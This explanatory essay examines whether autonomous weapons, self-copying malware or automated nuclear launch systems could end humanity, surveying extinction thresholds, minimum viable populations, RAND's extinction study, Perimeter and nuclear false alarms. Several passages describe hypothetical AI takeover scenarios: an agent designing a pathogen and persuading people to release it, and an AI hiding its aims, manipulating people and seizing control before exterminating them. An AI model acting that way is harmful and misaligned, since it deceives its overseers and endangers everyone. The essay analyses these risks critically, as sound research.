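# Could autonomous weapons or self-replicating malware end humanity?

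## What is the argument that a simple machine could end humanity?

The argument, called the capacity argument here, is that a machine could cause human extinction because of the destructive means it controls, whatever its intelligence. A nuclear arsenal that fires itself, a mass of armed drones or a self-copying computer program might be enough. Human extinction means the death of every human being, or of so many that the rest cannot sustain the species. Most writing on how machines might cause it concerns superintelligence, a hypothetical machine that far outthinks people at nearly everything. The capacity argument appears in a smaller literature.

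Human extinction has never happened, so it is usually illustrated by the asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs 66 million years ago. Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, call an impact of that size perhaps the clearest example of a threat to human existence. A global catastrophe harms people worldwide but can fall far short of extinction. Covid-19 was a global catastrophe that killed 4 million people in 18 months, by the physician John Sotos's count in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), or about one person in two thousand. Civilisational collapse is the loss of large-scale industry, trade and government, with survivors remaining. Smallpox did something like this to the Aztecs on a regional scale, and their descendants are alive today.

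Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. The best-known depiction is a fictional 2017 online video of "slaughterbots", small drones that recognise people and kill them with explosives. Malware is software made to do harm, or to act on a computer without its owner's consent. A famous example is Stuxnet, which damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant. A worm is malware that copies itself from computer to computer without a person having to run it. In 2017, the WannaCry worm locked files around the world and demanded payment to release them.

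### The premises, and the word "could"

Set out in steps, the capacity argument runs:

1. Means of destruction on a sufficient scale already exist.
2. A machine can control them.
3. Controlling them takes no general intelligence, that is, no ability to solve problems of many different kinds.
4. Therefore a simple machine could cause human extinction.

The claims about control are easy to accept. A thermostat runs a furnace without understanding heat, and a computer could send a launch signal with no more understanding than that. Whether anyone has wired an arsenal that way is a separate question. The phrase "on a sufficient scale" is harder to assess because it is ambiguous. If it means only that very destructive weapons exist, the premise is clearly true, but extinction doesn't follow from it. If it means that somebody already has the means to kill everyone, the conclusion follows, but the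 premise is contested and needs separate evidence. The argument can seem stronger than it is if a reader accepts the premise in the first sense and then draws the conclusion that follows only from the second.

"Could" also has three meanings that are easy to confuse. It may mean that the story contains no contradiction, which is true of almost any story and doesn't show that the event is physically possible or likely. It may mean that the laws of nature and the available hardware permit the event, for example that there are enough warheads and their effects extend far enough. Establishing this takes measurements, such as of soot, battery life or the number of machines on a network. Or it may mean that the chance is large enough to deserve money and effort, and judging that requires some idea of how often the machines would be triggered and how often safeguards would hold. Vold and Harris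 want to separate extreme scenarios that are plausible, even at very low probability, from science fiction. They admit that the sorting has to be theoretical, since no such event has ever happened.

### What the machine controls

Sotos makes the best-developed case for leaving intelligence out of the argument. He divides any dangerous system into a central system, which decides, and peripheral systems, which act on the world. Weapons and biotechnology are peripheral systems. Words are too, because they move people to act. His example is Thomas Paine's pamphlet *Common Sense*, which helped bring on the American Revolution. However brilliant or evil it is, a central system cut off from all peripheral systems can't hurt anyone, much like a patient with locked-in syndrome.

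A system can be very destructive without being intelligent. In Sotos's terms, an asteroid as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs is a peripheral system whose central system has zero intelligence. His human example is Joseph Stalin, who killed a million people in 1937 and 1938. Stalin's brain was not superhuman, but it was connected to the Soviet security apparatus, and he could not have killed so many people with the same brain in Switzerland.

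The asteroid proves that destruction on this scale needs no mind behind it, but it doesn't settle whether any machine has a comparable peripheral system. An asteroid needs no plan because its effects go everywhere and nobody can switch it off. Sotos also points out that snakes, with their tiny brains, bite 5 million people a year and kill a hundred thousand of them. This is good evidence that intellect isn't everything, but snakes have never come close to wiping out humanity.

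Sotos considers biotechnology the most worrying peripheral system, well ahead of superintelligence, partly because of how many people might be able to misuse it. He estimates that only two individuals could each set off a nuclear catastrophe. By contrast, about 180,000 people published five or more papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, which he takes as a rough proxy for how many might be able to make a civilisation-ending plague. In his formula, a civilisation's expected lifetime shrinks as that number grows. Biotechnology also has wide public support and needs no heavy industry, and he expects defence to lag behind attack because a microbe can spread before anyone has a countermeasure ready.

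Simple software would also be available before a superintelligence. Designing a pathogen amounts to searching an enormous space of possible genomes, and software can narrow that search without general intelligence. Sotos calls such software a "savant", a system that does one task or a few far better than people can but has no general problem-solving ability. A pocket calculator is an example. A superintelligence would by definition have every savant's abilities, so the savants must come first, and malevolent people can use them immediately. When a superintelligence did arrive, it would join thousands of people who already had the means to end humanity.

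This supports the capacity argument only in part, for several reasons. Writing five papers that mention genetic techniques is a very loose test of whether someone could end civilisation, and Sotos concedes that this part of his essay is speculative. His "existential threat" includes collapse as well as extinction, and by collapse he means a profound loss of technological capacity, for instance to a level where interstellar communication is impossible, which many people could survive. The system he fears most is a malevolent human working with a savant. He treats killer robots as a future threat, and he calls the danger from a failure of networked computers debatable, since the world managed well enough in 1995 without depending on them. His essay therefore strongly supports the claim that intelligence matters less than people suppose, but gives much weaker support to the claim that a machine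 could end humanity alone.

### How far the hardware extends

Malware combines an unintelligent central system with peripheral systems that belong to someone else. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, place it in a grid of several dozen catastrophes. They sort these by the power of the AI, which they take as a guide to how much time remains to prepare, and by whose agency causes the disaster, which shows where to aim prevention.

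| Level of AI | Human error | Human terror | The machine's own goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI of today | Accident in critical infrastructure | AI in dangerous biotechnology | None |
| Narrow AI in robots | Wrong command to a robot army | Swarms of slaughterbots | None |
| "Young" AI, somewhat above most humans | None | None | AI kills people to gain world domination |
| "Mature" AI, in control of the Earth | None | None | AI turns everything into paperclips because its goal is to make them |

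In their full grid, too, the columns for machines with bad goals are empty at the narrow levels. A narrow machine does damage because a person made a mistake, launched an attack or took a gamble, or because the machine had a bug.

Turchin and Denkenberger say that a narrow AI "virus" (their term, which includes worms) becomes a global catastrophic risk if the kinds of hardware it infects are spread around the world, or if the infected hardware can act globally. The more powerful each machine is, the fewer the virus needs to infect. It would have to infect an enormous number of home robots, but not many control systems for nuclear weapons. The program itself might have only modest abilities, such as finding software flaws or writing convincing emails that trick people into installing it.

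This condition concerns only reach and leaves open how many people would die. Turchin and Denkenberger consider military robots, hacked infrastructure, automated biology labs and ransomware that pays for its own improvement, and conclude that a virus confined to any one of these domains would not cause an extinction-level catastrophe. A worse outcome would take many viruses at once, or one able to affect almost all computers, and in either case a deliberate design for maximum damage. They call even that outcome a "global catastrophe" rather than extinction. They do think that an attack on billions of sophisticated and largely autonomous robots might result in human extinction, but there are not billions of such robots. If the malware improved gradually, antivirus companies could prepare for it, and people could turn off the most vulnerable systems.

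They similarly judge that the slaughterbots in the video are unlikely to pose a global catastrophic risk as shown. Cheap manufacture and precise targeting could turn swarms of drones into weapons of mass destruction and start an arms race, but they think drones are more likely to add to instability between states than to cause a catastrophe on their own.

### The least capable machine that would do

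*Minimum Viable Exterminator*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is about how little ability a machine would need to kill all humans. The machine it describes lacks many abilities that an ordinary human has. The post defines it by three characteristics: it can design a method of killing everyone, it can act in the real world to carry the method out, and it can hold extermination as a lasting goal. The post's example is a program like AutoGPT, an early piece of software that let a language model pursue a goal over many steps. The program would use a specialised neural network to design a biological or chemical agent, then persuade people over the internet to make and release it. The program would not need to understand that it was also destroying itself.

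This machine is a good deal less simple than a worm. It plans, persuades and persists, and each of those is a place where the scheme can fail. The post's author lists four weaknesses:

- Killing everyone may be impossible without superintelligence. To deny this, the author concedes, is to assume that a very small team of human experts could already do it in theory, and the post leaves that to readers who know biology and chemistry.
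- People may refuse to help. The author's reply is that the Islamic State recruited openly online, and that Westerners travelled to Syria to join it without having met a member.
- If it is possible in theory, some human should have done it by now. The author answers that evolution has given people strong inhibitions against destroying their own kind, and that few of those who lack the inhibitions have the skill.
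- Success looks very unlikely for anything short of general intelligence, "well below" 1 per cent. The author agrees, and appeals to numbers: a billion-sided die rolled a hundred million times has about a 10 per cent chance of showing a one at least once.

The arithmetic of the die is right, but the example assumes that each attempt has some chance of success, which is the point in dispute. If no method available to the program can kill everyone, a hundred million copies of it have no chance either. The figure of a billion is also only an illustration, since nobody has measured how often such a program would succeed. The author does draw one reassuring conclusion from the example, which is that weaker or unluckier machines would probably try first and fail, and people might act in time if they noticed.

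Commenters on the post thought its conditions were too strict. One argued that the system need not be an agent or have a goal, as long as a human user could get it to produce a plan that leads to extinction. Another suggested that a suicidal sect might do the physical work. Both changes make the machine simpler by leaving the difficult parts to people, which makes it hard to say that the machine ended humanity.

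### Alone, or as one contributor

The opposing view is that only a highly capable agent could end humanity. *Minimum Viable Exterminator* opens by observing that most LessWrong writing on the subject, perhaps all of it, assumes this. The case for this view rests on what happens after the first attack, because people are scattered across the planet, depend on infrastructure to different degrees, and react. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that global disruption does not imply collapse and collapse does not imply extinction, so an argument for extinction has to explain why intervention, adaptation and plain survival would all fail. A worm does only what its code provides for, so it cannot devise a new plan when people shut down the machines it runs on, and a drone that has used up its explosive cannot work out where the survivors are hiding.

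Sienicki and Sienicki still reject the unqualified claim that superintelligence is required. They argue that specialised abilities, wide deployment and a role in important decisions can make a modest system highly consequential, but add that this does not show that a moderately capable system can cause extinction.

Much of the disagreement is about whether any peripheral system, once set off, would kill people everywhere without further guidance. If one would, as a large asteroid might, whatever sets it off can be as simple as a tripwire. Otherwise, something must find the survivors and deal with their countermeasures, which seems to require general intelligence, whether a machine's or a person's.

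People also confuse a machine that ends humanity by itself with one that only contributes. A machine ends humanity by itself if, once it has started, its effects kill everyone without any further human choice. It contributes if it makes that outcome more likely but people or other hazards are also needed to bring it about. Vold and Harris put most AI scenarios of this kind in the second group. When malicious people use AI to launch missiles or design a virus, they write, the AI is "just one link in the causal chain", and perhaps a distant one. They judge that autonomous weapons pose at most an indirect risk, through political disruption, failing states and mass murder by people. They also examine a scenario from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton in which killer drones somehow learn to act independently of their controllers and destroy humanity. They reply that "somehow" must mean a hacker,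 a malfunction or a runaway growth in intelligence, and that the last of these is just the superintelligence scenario.

Vold and Harris call a risk direct only if the event itself can reach and kill everyone, so extinction through ruined land and scarce food after a nuclear war counts as indirect. An indirect risk in this sense is not always a "contributor". If an arsenal fired without a human decision and killed everyone this way, it would still have acted by itself in the sense given above, because nobody would have chosen any step between the firing and the extinction.

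*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a borderline case of a simple machine ending humanity. States delegate the defence of their borders to fleets of tens of millions of drones and write their "red lines" into the software. One violation triggers an automatic response, which crosses a more serious red line, and the exchange grows into a world war that kills almost all humans. The drones need no general intelligence to follow a hard-coded rule. But human leaders keep tightening the rules throughout, partly because backing down looks weak, and Critch and Tsimerman classify the result as intentional killing by states. They define "omnicide" as the death of all or almost all humans. If "almost all" meant 99 per cent, about 80 million people would survive, and the scenario doesn't explain how they would die.

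Of the arguments that treat AI as a contributor, the most indirect is that AI will speed up the invention of other dangerous technologies and put them in more hands. AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk) lays out its premises and the main replies, which are that AI should also speed up the defences and that nobody has shown how large the effect is. This may well be a serious danger, but it is a different claim from the one about a machine that does the killing itself.

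### Four links

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide any extinction into phases: how the thing starts to cause damage, how it grows to the scale of a global catastrophe, and how it gets to everyone. In each phase, they argue, a layer of defence blocks most risks. Sienicki and Sienicki ask similar questions about AI and add one about permanence, namely what would put recovery out of reach for good. For the capacity argument this comes to four links, all of which the evidence has to bear out:

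1. Trigger: some event or decision sets the destructive system going.
2. Reach: its effects extend to the places where people live, including the remote ones.
3. Lethality: where the effects arrive, they kill nearly everyone.
4. Failure to recover: the people left are too few or too badly placed to sustain the species.

Strength in one link does not make up for weakness in another, and history has examples of each link failing. The world's nuclear arsenals have been ready for decades, but nobody has set them off. Snake venom is lethal but can't spread widely. Covid-19 spread worldwide but killed only a tiny fraction of the people it could have killed. The Black Death caused what Sotos calls demographic collapse across Europe, but the population eventually recovered.

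## How many people would have to die, and how hard are the last to reach?

The usual thresholds for a global catastrophe are well below extinction. *Extinction of the human species* cites a proposal by Bostrom and Cirkovic that a disaster counts if it kills 10 million people, about one person in 820. The Global Challenges Foundation sets the threshold at 10 per cent of the world's population. *A Fate Worse Than Warming?* sets it at a loss of 10 to 25 per cent and the disruption of at least one system the whole world relies on. A loss of 25 per cent would kill more people than any event in history but leave more than 6 billion of today's 8.2 billion alive.

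Beyond 99 per cent, each further nine in the death rate leaves a tenth as many survivors.

| Share of humanity killed | Survivors out of 8.2 billion |
|---|---|
| 99% | 82 million |
| 99.9% | 8.2 million |
| 99.99% | 820,000 |
| 99.999% | 82,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,200 |
| 99.99999% | 820 |

To leave fewer than 1,000 people alive, something has to kill about 99.99999 per cent of humanity. Getting there from 99.99 per cent takes only another 819,000 deaths, a hundredth of one per cent of the population, but continuing the same attack may not kill these people. It has already missed them, probably because they live far from anyone else, are resistant to the disease, or took shelter in time.

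A second attack may spare many of the same people as the first. A village on a remote island, for example, may escape both because it is remote. Two attacks that would each kill 99.99 per cent of people on their own would therefore leave more than the 82 or so survivors expected if surviving one had nothing to do with surviving the other.

The survivors' prospects also depend on how they are spread out. Suppose a disease infects everyone and kills all but one in 10,000, leaving 820,000 people alive worldwide. A town of 10,000 then has one survivor, and a city of 10 million has a thousand, most of whom have lost everyone they knew. If the same number survive because the disease never reaches them, they live in whole communities with their families, tools and crops, and their chances are far better.

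### The smallest group that could carry on

*Biological Effects of Gamma-Ray Bursts* quotes a common definition of a minimum viable population: the smallest isolated population with a 99 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years, despite natural catastrophes and chance variation in births, weather and genes. It also reports Franklin's 1980 suggestion that a population needs an effective size above 50 to stay fit in the short term. Effective size is roughly the number of people who contribute equally to the next generation, so the actual population usually has to be larger.

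Nobody can test on people how small a population can be and still survive, and many of the human estimates come from planners of voyages to other stars. According to *HERITAGE* (2017), the anthropologist John Moore estimated that a closed 200-year voyage would need a crew of 150 to 180. Cameron Smith's estimate for a five-generation voyage under strict genetic control was far larger, and later simulations represent it as 14,000. In *Computing the minimal crew*, Marin and Beluffi (2018) estimated a minimum of 98 for a voyage of 6,300 years.

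Marin and Beluffi's program steps through the voyage a year at a time. It removes people who die, pairs men and women of childbearing age at random, checks whether each couple is fertile and how closely they are related, and adds any children. Because chance plays such a large part, they repeated each voyage 100 times, and the smallest crew that never died out had 98 people. The conditions were favourable. Nobody was related at the start, the program adjusted births every year to the room on the ship, and there was only one disaster, which killed 30 per cent of the crew in year 2500 of the voyage. With 25 couples and a complete ban on inbreeding, about half of the crews died out.

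In other runs, survival depended on more than the size of the crew. When Marin and Beluffi held women to a fixed average of two children, a crew of 150 died out about a tenth of the way through the voyage, and a crew of 14,000 was gone by about year 1300 of the voyage, because an average of two does not make up for infertility and early deaths. A crew of 150 lasted the whole voyage when births were adjusted each year and the age range for having children was wide enough. Survivors on Earth would have no birth quota, but unlike the crew of a well-run starship, they would face hunger, injuries and a shortage of medicine.

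Salotti (2020), in *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet*, estimates that a settlement on Mars would need at least 110 people, a figure he calls rough. His model ignores genetics and compares the time needed for survival work with the time settlers have for it. He puts the available time at 31.25 per cent of their lives, after subtracting sleep, meals, rest, childhood and old age. One person alone would have to run every industry, but larger groups share buildings and machines, so each person has less work. Survivors on Earth would not have to produce their own air, but unlike settlers, they would not have been selected for their skills or equipped in advance.

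Some figures are lower still. *Challenges for the human immune system after leaving Earth* reports a simulation in which 22 people were enough to keep a Mars settlement's population at ten or more for 28 years. That is about one generation, so the result is almost no evidence about whether a species could survive from so few people.

The difference between the estimates of 98 and 14,000 matters little here, because even leaving fewer than 14,000 survivors would require killing more than 99.999 per cent of humanity. The larger uncertainty is whether the survivors could find one another, since 14,000 people scattered singly over the continents could not sustain a population unless they met.

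### Where the last people would be

Researchers most often recommend large, remote islands that grow their own food as refuges. *No Place to Hide?* uses New Zealand and Australia as its main examples and explains that the sea moderates such islands' climate, they can close their borders, and outsiders have difficulty reaching them. Small islands such as Tuvalu are less suitable because they are exposed to tsunamis and rising seas and seldom have the economy to support themselves. Even a large island may run short of fuel and medicine if it doesn't make its own. Cities would become deadly because they need food brought in continuously. According to *Impact of the Tambora volcanic eruption of 1815 on islands*, some climate models suggest that island nations in the Southern Hemisphere would suffer less than the northern landmasses if smoke or ash blocked the sunlight.

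The inhabitants of North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal, live by hunting, fishing and gathering, and they drive visitors away. There are probably no more than a few hundred of them, but the loss of every power station on Earth would make little difference to their daily lives. People in polar stations, submarines and shelters are also isolated, but they depend on supplies from outside. About a thousand people spend the winter in Antarctica, cut off for months and living on imported food and fuel. A missile submarine can hide more than a hundred people, most of them men, for two or three months before food runs low. People in a well-stocked bunker can hold out for longer, but they also have to come out eventually.

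These places would help to repopulate the world only if the danger outside had passed by the time people came out. None of them protects against everything. Distance, for example, keeps out an infection that travels with people but doesn't protect against a change in the atmosphere.

### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

In May 2025 Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. They tried to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. Killing nearly everyone did not count. They considered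 nuclear war, pathogens and climate change as possible methods.

A single convincing scenario would refute the hypothesis, but failing to find one among three methods can't prove it. The word "conclusively" also makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because a scenario that the team could neither confirm nor exclude doesn't count against it.

The RAND team judged that nuclear war would most likely leave survivors. It could not determine whether a pathogen attack was likely to cause extinction, and did not rule it out. Vermeer's article goes slightly further and calls pandemics a plausible extinction threat. He calculates that a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. However, he thinks someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that kills nearly everyone it reaches, and that an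 AI could spread it quickly around the world. The obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves once they heard what was happening. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the RAND report at length, describes a version in which drones spray a virus over populations. If enough people died, though, the infrastructure the AI runs on would almost certainly shut down.

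Climate change surprised the team most. Ordinary warming, even if an AI accelerated it, would leave at least the poles habitable. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. The team estimates that a few hundred megatons of these gases, less than the mass of plastic the world produces in a year, would make the whole planet uninhabitable. The report, as The Sociable quotes it, calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". It also admits that it is unclear what an AI would add, since people could presumably release the gases without one.

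From the three scenarios the team drew up a list of four things that an AI would need:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- control of the physical systems that do the damage, such as launch equipment or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it is doing until it is too late to stop;
- the ability to carry on without humans to maintain it, because finishing the job would take further action after society had started to collapse.

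Vermeer and his colleagues conclude that an AI lacking any of the four would fail. He adds in Scientific American that someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

### What a simple machine would lack

RAND's list describes what a killer would need for a campaign, in which it has to act repeatedly while people resist. A worm or an automatic launch system might gain control of physical systems, but it has none of the other three things on the list, so by that standard it lacks the capacity to end humanity. However, if a machine could set off something that would kill people everywhere without further action, as a large asteroid might, a few minutes of control would be enough.

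Without such a mechanism, somebody has to find the people who are left, and a simple machine is bad at this. Those who live furthest from roads, phones and power lines leave the fewest traces for it to follow. A fixed program also can't adjust when survivors change what they do. A community that hears of a plague closes its harbour, and one that sees aircraft attacking villages moves into the forest. The machine also needs electricity, fuel and spare parts, and the people who supplied them are dead, so the most isolated group has to stay hidden only until the machine stops working.

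Combining several weapons doesn't remove the difficulty. The RAND report, in a passage that The Sociable reproduces, points out that a pathogen might not need to stay more than 99 per cent lethal if someone also fired nuclear weapons at the surviving population centres. That is reasonable as arithmetic, but the attacker would need to know where those centres are and still have weapons to fire. A simple system that had used its whole arsenal on the first day, against a fixed list of targets, would have no weapons left and no way to locate the surviving centres.

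The heat-trapping gases are a better fit for a simple machine, because gas spreads through the whole atmosphere by itself and would outlast any shelter. But someone would first have to make hundreds of megatons of gas without being stopped. The RAND team argues that nobody could do this by accident, since it would mean hiding the work from human observers. No such stockpile is known to exist, but if people had already built one, a timer could release it, and that timer would meet every condition of the capacity argument.

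### Unlimited time

The Existential Risk Observatory's reply to RAND, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, objects that the RAND team had no reason to suppose that an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods, or that people could guess the plans of something much cleverer than they are. Its main argument is that an AI could take control first and cause extinction later. Conquerors seldom kill all their subjects. When German bombers killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam in 1940, the Netherlands surrendered, with 9 million inhabitants, so about one death per 10,000 people was enough. An AI might likewise take control by showing strength, manipulating what people believe or hiring people. Once securely in charge, it could cause extinction "by any means and over any timespan". A reply in the comments gives the timespan as billions of years.

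This answers part of RAND's analysis well. The last survivors are hard to reach largely because a sudden disaster warns people, who then scatter and hide. A ruler with no deadline can count its subjects, keep them supplied and wait. It can also order some of them to maintain the machines, which takes care of upkeep for as long as it wants them alive.

The Rotterdam comparison is weaker than it looks because the Dutch surrendered expecting most of their people to survive. People who knew that their new ruler meant to exterminate them would have much less reason to give up, so an AI would have to conceal its purpose for as long as resistance could hurt it. One commenter on the post complained that it gave no concrete example of how the killing would be done. Another complained that RAND had deliberately limited its study to methods of causing extinction, which loss of control does not by itself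 provide.

Even if the reply is right, it applies only to a machine that can govern. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that experts generally worry about two broad dangers, which are losing control of very powerful AI and people using such AI as a weapon. Governing means giving orders, noticing who disobeys and dealing with new kinds of plots for as long as the regime lasts. A worm can't do any of this. If it disabled every computer on Earth, it would have nobody under its command, and it would have disabled the machines it runs on. A simple system can operate only until its power runs out or the survivors stop it.

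### Extinction after a collapse

A machine that failed to kill everyone might still leave humanity too weak to survive a later disaster. According to a passage of the RAND report quoted by The Sociable, there could be a high risk of extinction "even with a viable surviving human population", because a small population is far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe. An eruption or epidemic that today's world would survive could wipe out a few thousand people living in one valley. The danger would also last a long time. A group of 5,000 growing by 1 per cent a year would need about 70 years to reach 10,000 and about 1,400 years to reach the present population.

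The demographers Swanson and Tayman (2025), in *Human Extinction*, project that humanity could die out around 2089 after a societal collapse. The date comes from a scenario with no births anywhere, so it is an estimate of how long the existing survivors would live. The calculation doesn't explain why people who had lost their cities, and with them most modern contraception, would all stop having children.

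The best reason to expect humanity to survive is that separate groups would have to die out separately. Suppose that 1,000 people survive in 20 isolated groups of 25 couples. If each group has a 50 per cent chance of dying out, as in Marin and Beluffi's simulation with inbreeding banned, and their fates are independent, the chance that all 20 die out is about one in a million. If each group's chance is 90 per cent, the figure rises to about 12 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative, since the simulation modelled a starship crew rather than survivors on Earth. Poisoned soil or a ruined climate would also affect all 20 groups together, in which case 20 groups would be little safer than one.

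Sienicki and Sienicki point out that two disasters with similar death tolls can lead to very different futures if one spares the knowledge and organisation people need to rebuild. They also warn against treating a delayed recovery as a permanent collapse. A society that has not recovered after a century may recover in the next, and anyone who claims it never will has to explain what would prevent it. Even a permanent loss of industry would not be extinction, since people lived without industry for nearly all of their history, though in far smaller numbers and with skills that most people alive today have never learned.

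If a machine wrecked civilisation and lasting damage from its attack killed the last survivors centuries later, the machine would still have ended humanity by itself. That would not be true if an unrelated volcanic eruption killed them.

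## Could machines start a nuclear war without a human decision?

In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Herman Kahn, a physicist and strategist at the RAND Corporation, imagined a machine that would meet every condition of the capacity argument. A country buries a device that can destroy all human life, too deep for any enemy to reach, and connects it to a computer that receives signals from hundreds of sensors around the country. If, say, five nuclear bombs explode on the country's soil, the computer sets off the device, and nobody can stop it, including the people who built it.

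Kahn called this the Doomsday Machine and used it to examine deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening an unbearable response. After a nuclear attack, retaliation no longer protects anyone, so an enemy may doubt that the surviving leaders would retaliate. An automatic response removes that doubt. Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, hard to set off by accident, and controllable, and he thought his machine would be better than the weapons of the day on almost every criterion except control.

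Kahn rejected the doomsday machine because deterrence can fail even with such a machine. If a part broke, or an enemy leader didn't believe the threat, everyone would die before anyone could intervene. He then applied the example to ordinary nuclear strategy. He thought people who find the machine intolerable have accepted a limit on how many lives a country may risk for its own defence, and should say where that limit lies for the weapons they already have.

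The thought experiment joins an automatic trigger to a weapon that leaves nobody alive. Governments have come much closer to building the trigger.

### From warning to launch

*Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) defines nuclear command, control and communications to cover the warning, communication and weapon systems and the people who order and carry out nuclear strikes or prevent unauthorised ones. In the United States, a decision to fire in response to a warning would go through four steps.

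| Step | What machines do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Satellites detect the heat of rocket engines, and radars pick up the missiles some minutes later | Crews monitor the equipment |
| Assessment | Computers estimate how many missiles there are and where they will land | Officers judge whether the warning is genuine and brief the president |
| Authorisation | Secure lines connect the president with military commanders | The president decides whether to fire and chooses a plan |
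| Release | A coded message goes out to submarines, bombers and missile bunkers | Crews check the codes, and at least two people act together to launch |

A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a nearby submarine can take less than 15 minutes. Detecting and assessing the attack takes up part of that time. A president who wanted to fire before the warheads landed might have under ten minutes to decide, and nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch.

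Automated sensors have long been used to detect possible attacks, and their use is uncontroversial. If a machine also assessed the sensor data, the president would still decide whether to launch, but based on a judgement that nobody had checked. An arsenal becomes an autonomous nuclear weapon only when no person has to authorise or release the weapons at the time of launch.

No state is known to have built a system that can launch nuclear weapons without a human decision, and Maas and colleagues find that few seem seriously interested. Some American commentators have called for an automatic system, but senior defence officials have ruled it out, and Chinese work on military AI does not appear to focus on automated launch. There may also be technical obstacles. A machine-learning system that picks nuclear targets would need many reliable images of things like mobile missile launchers, and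 such images are scarce. This wouldn't prevent anyone from building a tripwire like Kahn's, which only has to detect explosions and send a signal.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union came closest to automating a nuclear launch with Perimeter, which Western writers often call Dead Hand. Its leaders feared that American missiles could kill them before they ordered retaliation. Maas and colleagues describe a system with a few human operators. Once someone switched it on in a crisis, it would launch the arsenal more or less automatically if its sensors detected signs of a nuclear attack and it had lost contact with the Kremlin.

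The journalist David Hoffman gives a fuller account in *The Dead Hand* (2009), relying heavily on Valery Yarynich, a retired officer who had worked on Soviet nuclear command. In a crisis, the leadership would give preliminary approval. A crew of officers in a deep bunker would then check whether it had lost contact with the leaders and whether there had been nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, which sensors could detect by their light, radiation and shock. If all these conditions held, the crew would launch a few command rockets that carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. As they flew over the country, the rockets would broadcast launch orders to the missiles below. Soviet planners also considered a version without a crew but, by Hoffman's account, rejected it.

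Perimeter went on duty in 1985. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakaev, told a Russian newspaper that it was still on duty. Writers have claimed, on little evidence, that Perimeter is permanently switched on, that it has a mode that needs no crew, and that Russia has added artificial intelligence to it. Russia has not published the design, and the former officers who described the Soviet system can't say what engineers have changed since.

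Perimeter, as documented, is not an autonomous nuclear weapon because officers have to launch the command rockets. It is hard to judge how much of a safeguard those officers would be. The leaders would have given their approval earlier, without knowing what the sensors would later detect, and the officers would be unable to consult anyone. Britain handles the same problem with sealed letters, in which each prime minister tells submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. A commander has to open the letter and act on it.

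Yarynich defended Perimeter as a safety measure. He argued that leaders who trusted it to retaliate after their deaths had less reason to fire on an uncertain warning, and could wait to see whether any bombs landed. This also explains why the Soviet government kept it secret, since secrecy would defeat the purpose of a doomsday machine meant to frighten an enemy. The argument is good for false warnings, but it doesn't cover a real explosion, from an accident or a terrorist's bomb, that coincides with a breakdown in communications while the system is switched on.

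### Poseidon

Russia's Poseidon is a torpedo about 20 metres long, powered by a nuclear reactor and armed with a nuclear warhead. A submarine carries it out to sea. Vladimir Putin announced it in 2018, and in October 2025 he said that Russia had tested one running on its reactor.

Maas and colleagues call Poseidon an autonomous nuclear drone, which is a fair description of how it navigates. After release it would have to steer itself across an ocean, probably out of contact for most of the way, since radio waves hardly penetrate seawater. But on the public evidence, people would decide to release it and choose its target, as they do with a ballistic missile, which also guides itself after launch.

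Unlike a missile, the weapon could take days to reach its target. In that time the war might end or the reason for the attack might turn out to be a mistake, and it is unclear whether anyone could call the weapon back. Reports that it carries a cobalt bomb, which would spread long-lasting radioactivity, are unconfirmed.

### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at the headquarters of North American air defence in Colorado, the Pentagon and the headquarters of the American bomber force showed a large Soviet missile attack. Data from a simulated attack had entered the live warning system. Fighters took off, bomber crews went on alert, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations directly, learned that none had detected a missile, and dismissed the warning after about six minutes.

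A 46-cent computer chip caused the next alarm. It was part of the equipment that carried messages from Colorado to the other headquarters. This equipment constantly sent a message reporting zero missiles to show that the line was working. On 3 June 1980 the chip failed and began putting twos in place of some of the zeros, so screens showed two missiles, then 220. Bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers kept changing and differed between screens in different places. Duty officers checked the sensors and again found nothing. The fault came back three days later.

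During one of these alarms, an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, to tell him that 220 missiles were on their way, then called again to say the number was 2,200. Brzezinski was about to telephone the president when a third call cancelled the alarm. Accounts differ on whether this happened in 1979 or 1980.

The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 came from the sensors themselves. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow that received data from the country's new early-warning satellites. Shortly after midnight, the system reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more, and gave the warning its highest reliability rating. US-Soviet relations were already terrible, and less than a month earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner with 269 people on board.

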